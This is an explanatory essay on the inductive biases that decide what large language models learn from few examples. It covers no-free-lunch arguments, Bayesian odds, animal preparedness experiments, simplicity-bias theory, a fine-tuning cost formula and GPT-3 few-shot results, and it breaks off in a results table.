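# What large models learn from a few examples, and the inductive biases that decide it

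## What an inductive bias is and why a few examples need one

A large language model is a neural network, made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, that learns by predicting text. The first and longest stage of its training, pretraining, now routinely uses trillions of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). Companies and users then adapt the resulting base model to their own purposes, often with only a dozen examples in a prompt or a few hundred in a short further round of training. The model learns some lessons immediately, needs thousands of examples for others, and never applies some beyond the examples themselves.

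The number of examples cannot explain the difference by itself, because a few examples always fit many rules. Suppose a user shows a model twelve restaurant reviews. The six labelled 1 are favourable and long, and the six labelled 0 are hostile and short. "Label by tone" and "label by length" both fit all twelve. To label a short favourable review, the model has to follow one of these rules or some third one, and the twelve reviews give no reason to choose one over another.

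In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples equally well. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Gordon and desJardins report that in 1980 he counted as bias anything, apart from "strict consistency with the instances," that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another. The term is not a criticism. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. They can give different answers without either making a mistake about the evidence. One offers "3,4 -> 5" because it reasons along the number line. The other offers "3,4 -> 3" because it favours strings that share characters with the original.

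### Three ways of learning from examples

During in-context learning, a model reads the examples in its prompt as text and continues in the same manner. Its weights do not change, so what it learned is lost once the examples leave the prompt. According to Griffiths and colleagues, this ability comes from training to predict the next token and does not have to be built in separately.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights to fit a smaller set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common form that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small added update. Fine-tuning often goes through the same examples several times, and each pass over an example is called an exposure.

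In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training doesn't have to show the model a correct answer.

Inductive bias enters each of these at a different point. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed, so a model's bias towards tone or length must already be in the weights or come from the wording of the prompt. Fine-tuning adds the biases of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error. In reinforcement learning, the model's starting tendencies limit what it can learn, because training can't strengthen an answer that the model never produces.

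### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, show that a learner cannot generalize from examples without some bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that needs only counting. With n possible inputs and k possible labels, kⁿ different functions assign a label to every input. After the learner sees the correct labels of m inputs, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit. For any input whose label is still hidden, these functions split evenly over the k possible labels, with kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions for each.

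The theorem assumes that every target function is initially equally likely. Under that assumption, each of the k possible labels for an unseen input still has probability 1/k, however many examples the learner has seen, so no method beats chance. The result applies only to inputs outside the training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that training examples are excluded because a learner can always reproduce them, so including them would be misleading about how well it generalises.

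Ebtekar and colleagues work through a case with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict the label for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would say 0, using the rule f₁(x) = x. But the rule f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, fits just as well and sends 0 to 9.

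The second rule looks contrived, but a preference for small families of rules doesn't exclude it. There are only 361 straight-line rules on these numbers, against 130,321 cubic ones, and a large family can fit almost any three points by luck. However, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that f₂ also belongs to a small family. If we fix the terms x³ − 4x² and let the rest vary as in a straight line, we again get 361 rules. In statistical learning theory, a rule from a small family that does well on the training examples will probably do about as well on new ones, but the theory doesn't identify which small family contains the true rule. Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't solve this problem either, because it would fail badly on a simple rule like "round down to the nearest ten".

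Holding back some examples as a test does not solve this problem. A learner could draw rules at random until one passed the test, but that rule would still be no better than a guess on every input outside the training and test examples. Experience with earlier problems does not help either if the learner again starts from a uniform distribution, because learning which kinds of rule tend to be true is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to a toy model of evolution, in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives only if it gives the right output. If the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, then after three days of selection on inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on day four. Selection can strengthen a bias that the population already has, but it cannot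 create one.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on its assumption, which is very strange. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that if all sequences of sky colours are equally likely, then after a thousand years of blue skies, green is still just as probable tomorrow as blue, which nobody believes. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how real learning problems are distributed and how well a learner's bias matches them. Real problems have structure, and a single learner can do well on many of them if its bias suits that structure. The theorem does establish that such success has a cause outside the examples, and that a bias which helps on one task can hurt on another. The usual candidate for the bias of neural networks is simplicity bias, a preference for rules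 that have a short description or take little to encode in the network's weights. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes it as a good prior on average but not necessarily the best one for a given task.

### How many examples it takes to change a learner's mind

A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities over rules, fixed before the learner sees any example. For a contest between two rules, Bayes' theorem (the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) takes a short form:

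posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first rule divided by that of the second before seeing the example, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the example if the first rule is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. With several independent examples, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each example.

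In the review example, the true rule might be tone and its rival length, with labels wrong 10% of the time. A short favourable review would then get the label 1 with probability 0.9 if tone is the true rule, but only 0.1 if length is, because the label would have to be a mistake. A review on which the competing rules give different answers is called a disambiguating example, and each correctly labelled one favours the true rule 9 to 1.

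Now let the learner start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against tone. One such review brings them down to about 111 to 1, a second to about 12 to 1 and a third to about 1.4 to 1. The fourth tips them to 6.6 to 1 in favour. If the learner starts at a million to 1 against, six examples leave it just short of even odds and the seventh takes it past. A prejudice a thousand times stronger costs only three more examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds. It is far more sensitive to noise in the labels:

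| Share of wrong labels | Ratio per example | Examples to overturn 1,000 to 1 | Examples to overturn 1,000,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 18 | 35 |

These counts assume that the disambiguating examples are labeled correctly. A wrong label divides the odds by the same factor that a correct label multiplies them by, so it cancels one correctly labeled example.

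Both rules predict the label 1 for a long favourable review, so that label has probability 0.9 under either rule and the ratio is 1. Such examples are ambiguous, and even a thousand of them leave the odds between tone and length unchanged. They may rule out a third rule, such as "label everything 0", and a learner may score very well on further reviews of the same kind, but the prior still decides between tone and length. A large data set can therefore provide little evidence on a particular question if few of its examples separate the rules at issue. The number of disambiguating examples a learner needs before it switches rules is therefore also a rough measure of its prior.

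The formula describes neural networks imperfectly. It assumes an ideal reasoner, for whom a second look at the same example adds no evidence, whereas in fine-tuning a second exposure changes the weights again. Also, if a rule starts with a probability of zero, no finite number of examples can raise it, and some network designs come close to this. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, are general networks with some connections removed and others forced to share weights, so that they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this a hard constraint and contrasts it with soft inductive biases, under which the network can represent a wide range of solutions but favours some. The odds calculation makes sense for soft biases, which enough evidence can in principle overcome.

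### Rats, bats and flies

Animal psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1960s. The prevailing general-process learning theory held that the laws of learning are universal, so researchers could discover them using any convenient animal and task, such as a rat pressing a lever. John Garcia began to doubt this while studying low doses of radiation. The doses had little visible effect on his rats, except that they drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came from glass. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* how this difference suggested that the taste of the water was responsible.

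Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, paired each of two kinds of cue with each of two kinds of harm. Rats licked a spout that gave saccharin-flavoured water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. One group became ill afterwards, from radiation or an injection of lithium. Another group received a shock to the feet. After several trials, they tested the rats' responses to the taste and to the light and noise separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

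The experiment is convincing because it crossed the cues with the harms. If it had included only the ill rats, one could say that tastes are easier to notice. If taste had been the only cue, illness might have seemed a stronger punishment than shock. Neither explanation predicts that the more effective cue changes with the harm. The rats were already inclined to link certain cues with certain harms. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some advisers objecting that it had too many treatments and others that it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated the design using the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues, and got the same pattern.

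However, the original experiment had no control groups. Every rat received a cue together with a harm, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a learned association from a temporary sensitivity. Illness might make rats wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make them jumpy about lights and noises, even if they had learned no association. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland raised a possibility of this kind in 1976, and Van Miller and Michael Domjan found evidence for it in 1981. Shock heightened reactions to lights and sounds but not to taste, while illness heightened only reactions to taste. Both effects were brief, with the one from shock gone after five minutes and the one from illness gone after six hours.

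Miller and Domjan therefore ran the experiment with a single conditioning trial, so there was no earlier trial whose effects could carry over. In the most careful version, every conditioned rat received both the shock and the illness, a day apart, and only the first followed the cue. When tested several days later, rats almost completely stopped drinking if the cue had been a light paired with shock or a taste paired with illness. They showed no sign of learning when light was paired with illness or taste with shock. The rats might also have learned this selectivity from experience, since every meal links a taste to how the stomach feels afterward. But one-day-old pups showed the same selectivity in a version that replaced light and noise with the texture of a cardboard floor. The evidence for the effect is thus stronger than the famous experiment provided, though it comes from fewer studies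 than the effect's place in textbooks suggests. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen with the full crossed design, five of them from his own group, compared with about three thousand reports on taste aversion in general.

Martin Seligman gave the idea its usual name, preparedness, in a 1970 review. He proposed that evolution has left animals prepared to associate certain events, unprepared to associate others, and contraprepared to associate others still. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* explains that these categories differ in how much training an association needs. A prepared association can take as little as one trial, while an unprepared one takes many pairings. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, gave an example from his own life. Six hours after eating steak with sauce béarnaise, he began to vomit, and the sauce tasted foul to him for the next thirteen years.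 He developed no aversion to the steak or the plates. Knowing that stomach flu was going round and that the sauce hadn't made him ill made no difference. Although researchers cited his article, Seligman considered it a failure because they went on studying what species have in common.

Bats show how wide the range can be. *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016), a researcher's blog post, describes a flower-feeding species that learns the location of food in one trial. In one experiment, food always came with one of two very different shapes, while the shapes swapped sides. The bats took more than 5,000 trials to reach 85% correct because they could not stop attending to the side. The swaps made these trials disambiguating, because "go to that place" and "go to that shape" gave different answers. An insect-eating bat of another species accidentally fell into a bowl of mealworms once, then kept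 attacking that bowl when it was empty and largely ignored a full one of a different shape.

*Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) tested whether evolution can produce such leanings in fruit flies. The flies chose between two egg-laying sites that differed in colour and smell, and quinine, a bitter substance, marked the site where eggs would not survive. Colour was the more reliable sign of quinine for some populations, and odour for others. After 40 generations, each population learned better about the cue that had been more reliable for its ancestors. The experimenters set the reliabilities and predicted the outcome, but they let egg survival determine selection instead of choosing good learners themselves. In an account published by her university, Dunlap named the statistical reliability of the association as the key variable (UMSL, 2014).

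### Where the comparison with language models holds

Both the findings and the methods of the animal work carry over to models. A model, like a rat, may learn one pairing from very few examples and fail to learn another as readily, even though the two seem equally easy. The number of examples needed depends as much on the learner as on the lesson. If a model quickly picks up a behaviour in response to some phrase, that may be because the phrase is conspicuous, the behaviour is easy, or the two suit each other, and only a crossed design can separate these explanations. The sensitisation objection also applies, since a round of fine-tuning may shift a model's behaviour generally, whatever the examples contained. A comparison therefore needs a model trained on the same material with the pairing broken.

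The comparison fails on where the predispositions come from. A day-old rat pup has had almost no chance to learn, but a base model has been through pretraining. The model's predispositions have several sources, which researchers can change one at a time. One is the architecture, or how the model's units are connected. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) cites the finding that convolutional networks need less data than plain ones to learn to classify images. Another is the optimiser. Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training data, and *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that different optimisers can end up at qualitatively different ones.

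A model's starting weights are another source of inductive bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights* points to work in which the same architecture shows very different inductive biases depending on those weights. Earlier training can supply them, so there is no sharp line between built-in and learned biases. That training need not involve language. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) first trains language models on artificial grammars, cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules), piano music or protein sequences, to see which of these better prepares a model to learn a natural language.

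Ordinary pretraining has the same kind of effect on a far larger scale. Networks that start from random weights often rely on shallow shortcuts and fail to combine familiar parts in new ways, and for decades critics thought these failures were inherent to neural networks. Griffiths and colleagues conclude from recent results that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases, including ones for learning from a few examples and for rule-like behaviour. The make-up of the data matters as well as its amount. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and colleagues on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer trained on varied data learned to look things up by their content, which also worked on unfamiliar material, while one trained on uniform data learned a shortcut based on position that failed on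 such material.

So when a model picks up the tone rule from four reviews, much of its apparent aptitude for the task may come from the millions of reviews it was trained on earlier. This makes no immediate difference to the person who supplies the four examples, because the odds are calculated the same way from whatever prior the model has at that moment. It matters to anyone who wants to change the prior, because a bias learned from data can shift with different data. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives part of that dependence for a simplified network.

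Ebtekar and colleagues argue that pretraining could not have produced useful biases in a learner that began with none, so some must come from the architecture, the optimiser and the initial random weights. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses one sign of such biases. In experiments from 2024, language models learned English more easily than any of the "impossible" variants tested, which were artificial languages that break constraints human languages appear to obey. The experimenters attributed the difference to biases that fit the structure of language and may or may not be specific to it.

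Dunlap and Stephens could predict which flies would learn which cue because they set the reliabilities themselves and had a model that linked reliability to learning. Nobody can yet make such predictions for language models outside toy settings. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that choosing a training method or architecture for a given data set still relies largely on trial and error.

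## Mathematical theories of which solutions are cheap to learn

Many different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same function, meaning the same output for every possible input. Theorists study this through the map from weights to functions. If some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others, a network with random weights will compute those functions more often. The network's prior over functions is the probability of each function under random weights.

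A very small network shows how uneven the map from settings to functions can be. A perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds an offset, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its two weights and offset can each be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. This gives 64 settings, and there are 16 conceivable functions of the two inputs. The output is always 0 for 21 settings and always 1 for 13, so more than half of the settings produce a constant function. No setting produces the function "output 1 if exactly one input is 1". *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* repeats this count over all 16.8 million settings of a perceptron with seven inputs, whose weights and offset take up 24 bits in total.

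To say what counts as a simple function, researchers use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the function's table of outputs. No program can calculate it in general, so they approximate it with file compression and treat a table as simple if it compresses well. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* gives simplicity bias as an upper limit:

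P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a random input to the map, here a random set of weights, produces the output x. K(x) is the approximate complexity of x, and a and b are constants that can usually be fitted with a little sampling. If a is 1, the upper limit on a function's probability falls by a factor of about a million for every 20 extra bits needed to describe the function. Complex functions must therefore be rare, although some simple ones may be rare too. The same pattern appears in maps unrelated to learning, such as those that determine the shapes of proteins and RNA molecules.

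### What happens when the bias is weaker

Simplicity bias could accompany good generalisation without causing it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, note that earlier studies usually had no way to change the bias by much. They found a way to do so in networks whose units use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. Drawing the random starting weights from a wider distribution makes these networks chaotic and weakens their bias towards simple functions.

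Their main test used functions of seven inputs that are each 0 or 1, which gives 128 input patterns and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. For each width of the distribution, they drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions the networks computed. They then trained networks on 64 of the patterns until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the first 64 patterns perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the rest, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias (width 1) made far fewer errors than networks with the weak bias (width 8). The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets.

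Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this wasn't enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to learn a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions that are 100 bits more complex are about 1,000 times more probable as a group, because 2^(0.1 × 100) is 1,024. The width-8 networks were in this position and typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the width-1 networks most often learned simpler ones.

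In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the target's complexity, the random learner's error rose steadily. The width-1 networks' error barely changed, because these networks rarely found complex solutions anyway.

The image experiments provide weaker evidence. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, networks with more widely spread starting weights or more layers generalised worse, and random weights produced complex functions more often. When the researchers replaced 25% or 50% of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. These results fit the theory, but the systems were too large for a full calculation. Changing the starting weights also changes where the optimiser begins, so this change alone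 doesn't isolate the prior's effect. For the Boolean functions, the researchers dealt with this by using only the prior and the training data to predict how complex the learned functions would be. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks.

### Starting weights or the optimiser?

The standard way to train a network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each step on a small random batch of examples. A large literature attributes good generalisation to SGD itself. Many studies report that SGD ends up in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error, and that networks in flatter regions generalise better, although other researchers dispute the link. In logistic regression, a simple method for separating two classes, gradient descent provably converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

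Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared networks trained by SGD with networks whose random weights fit the same training data. In one experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images to separate even from odd handwritten digits, then recorded its answers on 100 more. A network that fits the training images perfectly could give any of about 10³⁰ sets of answers on those 100. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts and counted how often each set appeared. They then estimated how often the same sets would appear among random weights that fit the training images. Such weights are too rare to find by random sampling, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

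For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰ possible ones, made up 90% of the total probability under both methods. The average error on the test images was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% for the random-weights estimate. Agreement was similar on clothing images, film reviews and a small set of ionosphere measurements, and with several variants of SGD. They concluded that most of the inductive bias comes from the map from weights to functions rather than from SGD.

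However, this does not rule out a substantial role for the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues could compare only functions common enough to appear in their samples, and they found small but measurable effects of the optimiser and the batch size. They also cite work in which random sampling and SGD differed more in networks of finite width. Moreover, the agreement may partly reflect how SGD works. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if the noise in SGD's steps were equal in all directions, constant over time and of the right strength, SGD would itself sample weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability. Such an optimiser would match the random-weights estimate because of its noise.

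The two sides are also partly answering different questions. In their 2025 work, Mingard and colleagues ask why networks with far more weights than examples generalise at all, and leave aside why one such network does better than another. They accept that SGD probably lets networks learn new features, and even suggest that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial bias towards simplicity.

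### Simple in which language?

Complexity depends on the language of description. Changing the programming language alters the Kolmogorov complexity of any function by at most a fixed number of bits. That number is negligible for very long objects but can matter for a rule that takes only a few dozen bits. The compression method similarly depends on the fixed order in which the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs. A different order would make some simple functions look complex. They report similar results with other measures, which is reassuring for these small networks.

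In the review example, "label by length" is probably the simpler rule for a network with random weights, because tone depends on the meanings of thousands of words. But if a pretrained network already has a unit that tracks tone, it needs to change very little to learn "label by tone". Pretraining changes which rules are simple for a network, so we can't use the prior of a random network to predict what a pretrained model will learn from a few reviews. We need a theory of training that starts from pretrained weights.

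### How pretraining makes a feature cheaper

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* works this out for diagonal linear networks. Such a network multiplies each input feature by a first-layer weight w and a second-layer weight v, then adds up the results. A feature's overall weight is the product of v and w. (The full model has a positive and a negative copy of each pair of weights, so that the overall weight can start at zero.) The network can compute only weighted sums, but its training resembles that of deeper networks because each overall weight is a product.

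A neural network can learn in either of two ways. In lazy learning, it keeps its features almost unchanged and adjusts only how much it uses each one. In rich learning, also called feature learning, it changes the features themselves to suit the task. In a diagonal network trained from scratch, lazy learning leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which usually relies on many features. Rich learning leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which relies on only a few. Large starting weights make lazy learning more likely.

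The theory covers two rounds of training. The network first trains on the pretraining task until it makes no errors. It then keeps its first-layer weights, while its second-layer weights go back to a fixed value γ, with the positive and negative copies balanced so that its output is zero again. Finally, it trains on the fine-tuning task until it makes no errors there either. If there are fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit. The theorem states that training ends at the set with the lowest total cost, where giving a feature the weight z costs

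q_k(z) = (√k / 4) × [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) × arcsinh(2z/√k)]

The function arcsinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, grows like a logarithm for large values. The number k differs from feature to feature, and for feature d it is

k_d = [2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_d/c)²)) + γ²]²

Here β_d is the feature's weight at the end of pretraining, and c is the overall size of the initial weights. λ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the first layer started with the larger weights. This penalty describes where gradient descent ends up, and the programmer never adds it to the training objective.

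For example, let c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, and compare the cost of giving weight 1 to a feature that pretraining never used and to one that had weight 1 in pretraining:

| Quantity | Pretraining weight 0 | Pretraining weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| √k | 0.04 | 2.0201 |
| 2z/√k, with z = 1 | 50 | 0.990 |
| arcsinh(2z/√k) | 4.605 | 0.874 |
| Value of the square bracket | 181.25 | 0.458 |
| Cost, q_k(1) | 1.81 | 0.23 |

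The familiar feature is nearly eight times easier to learn because pretraining has left it with a first-layer weight of about 1.005, against 0.141 for the unused feature. When fine-tuning starts, the second-layer weights are zero. The first-layer weight scales both how fast the second-layer weight changes and how much each change affects the output. The response to an error therefore depends on the square of the first-layer weight, and the familiar feature initially responds about 50 times faster.

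Now suppose these two features always have the same value in the fine-tuning examples, as tone and length did in the twelve reviews. Any two weights that add to 1 fit equally well. Dividing the weight in proportion to √k gives the lowest total cost, with 0.98 on the familiar feature and 0.02 on the new one. If the features later differ, the network's output depends almost entirely on the familiar one, unless fine-tuning includes disambiguating examples that this solution doesn't fit.

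### Four regimes of fine-tuning

Making pretraining features easy to reuse helps only if the new task needs them. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* identifies four regimes, which differ in whether the network benefits from pretraining and whether it concentrates on a few features. It compares them on three tasks, which use none, all, or only a small subset of the pretraining features.

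| Regime | Settings that lead to it | Solutions that training favours | Where it generalised best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | A few features, old or new | No shared features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small c, λ near 1 | Many old features, each used a little | All features shared |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Very large c or γ | Many features, old or new | None of the three tasks |
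| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate λ, small c and γ | A few features, mostly old ones | A small subset of the old features |

The cost formula shows how the settings move a network between regimes. With c at 0.01 and γ at 0, changing λ from 0 to −0.99 lowers the ratio of the unused feature's cost to the familiar one's from about eight to about two. Setting λ to 0.99 raises the ratio to twelve. If we instead set γ to 10, the two costs are almost equal, and the network gets practically no benefit from pretraining. Only these ratios matter, since multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change which solution has the lowest cost.

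No setting maximizes both the reuse of old features and the concentration of weight on a few features. Reuse depends on large first-layer weights from pretraining, and large weights make learning lazy. Within the single network in the λ = 0 example, splitting a weight of 1 equally between two familiar features lowers the penalty by 48%, while splitting it between two new features lowers it by only 19%. The network is therefore only weakly biased toward spreading weight across new features.

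The effect of λ also depends on how well pretraining went. If pretraining used too few examples to find the right weights, a lower λ can help even when the two tasks share all their features, because it lets the network correct what it learned in pretraining. If pretraining was very poor, λ makes little difference because the network has hardly anything to reuse.

### How far the theory reaches

The cost formula has a proof, but the predictions of how well each regime generalises come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for calculating the typical behaviour of very large random systems. The method isn't fully rigorous in general, though mathematicians have since confirmed its results for related problems. The researchers also checked the predictions by training diagonal networks with 5,000 features. In the formula for k, the theorem has γ² where the derivation in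 the appendix implies 2γ². This small discrepancy disappears when γ is 0, as in the worked example.

A bigger problem is how much diagonal networks differ from language models. A diagonal network starts with a fixed list of separate features and cannot combine them into new ones, while much of what a language model learns depends on such combinations. The theory also describes a network whose output is reset to zero before fine-tuning, whereas a language model starts fine-tuning with all its existing behaviour. Nobody has a list of a language model's features and their pretraining weights to put into the formula. The values of 1.81 and 0.23 illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how many examples a real model would need.

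The researchers therefore tested the direction of the effects in larger networks. They trained an image network on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard photograph collection, then fine-tuned it on the other two. Shrinking the initial weights of the earlier layers, which corresponds to a negative λ, improved generalisation after fine-tuning. Increasing the initial weights throughout the network made generalisation worse, and shrinking those of the final layer helped with an intermediate number of examples. After fine-tuning, the network's internal activity varied along fewer dimensions, and nearly all of them were kept from pretraining, as expected in the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers still helped when the researchers changed the optimiser, split the classes differently or used images of house numbers.

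The other test used a small transformer and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The transformer first learned to add and multiply with the moduli 33, 145 and 194 (the numbers at which the count wraps around). It then trained on nine moduli, some of them new. This second task is addition according to the appendix text but multiplication according to the figure caption. Smaller starting weights in the embedding, the layer that turns each input number into a list of values, generally helped. Moduli that shared no prime factor with the original three were noticeably harder, which fits the idea that fine-tuning is easier when it can reuse existing features.

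These tests show that starting weights affect fine-tuning in nonlinear networks, mostly in the expected direction, but they don't check the formula itself. In the image tests, the researchers did not control how many features the tasks shared, and some differences between neighbouring settings were too small to rank. The tests also don't settle the theory's most distinctive prediction, that the best setting reverses when the tasks overlap completely.

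Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, get closer to language models by studying how a learner handles a rule with an exception. The learner sees neighbouring pairs from a ranking of A to G, such as "A above B" and "B above C", plus one pair that breaks the order, "E above C". Ideally it memorises the exception and still infers that B is above F. They analyse a lazy learner whose behaviour depends on a number α between 0 and 1. At 0, it represents the two items in a pair separately, so it can rank all the items but can't memorise the exception. At 1, it represents each pair as a unit, so it memorises every pair it sees but infers nothing about other pairs.

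Between these extremes, the answer for a pair seen in training is a mixture:

answer = m × correct label + (1 − m) × difference in rank, with m = α / (α + p)

Here p is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With α = 0.15, a typical value for a network with one hidden layer, memorisation's share is 75% when p is 0.05 and 25% when p is 0.45. For pairs it has not seen, the learner uses only the difference in rank. The exception distorts these ranks and typically reverses the order of C, D and E, which can lead to wrong answers about other pairs. Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned pretrained language models on ordered relations. The models generalised by the rule and made the kinds of systematic mistake that the theory predicts. A theory of lazy learning can therefore describe some fine-tuning of language models, at least on artificial rankings. This does not show that all fine-tuning is lazy,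 a question that measurements of LoRA updates can help investigate.

### Whether one architecture can suit every task

The architecture also determines which functions are easy to learn, and a developer normally must choose one architecture for everything the model will do. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* tests how much this compromise hurts performance. A transformer contains a few fixed curves that make it more than a linear model. The researchers replaced them with adjustable curves and optimised their shape for one data set, using examples that were not used to train the weights. They then froze the curves and trained new transformers from scratch, either on the same data set or on another. If curves optimised for one task also help with another, the two tasks need similar inductive biases.

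On small algorithmic tasks such as addition, copying and checking whether parentheses match, the optimised transformers did much better than standard ones. They learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster, and their results depended less on the random starting weights. Few of these gains carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. On many other tasks, the optimised transformers did worse than standard ones.

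By contrast, the optimised curves improved accuracy only slightly on English text and computer code, usually by less than one percentage point on a set of children's stories. Code benefited somewhat more than English. Curves optimised for one language data set worked about as well on the others. The standard transformer therefore seems well suited to language and much less suited to exact procedures, though small changes can improve it on both.

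These results don't rule out a single architecture that does well at everything. The researchers optimised each set of curves for one narrow data set, never for several at once, and changed only a small part of the design. Their models were also tiny by current standards. The differences may vanish with more data, but an unsuitable bias does the most harm when a learner has only a few examples.

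## Whether examples in a prompt teach a task or only identify it

Because in-context learning leaves the weights fixed, researchers can study a model's prior by changing the examples in its prompt and comparing its answers. They disagree about whether the examples teach the model a new task or only identify which task from pretraining the user wants.

### GPT-3 and the first few-shot tests

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead kept GPT-3's weights fixed and tested it with three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one example, and few-shot prompts included as many examples as would fit in the model's limit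 of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
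| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

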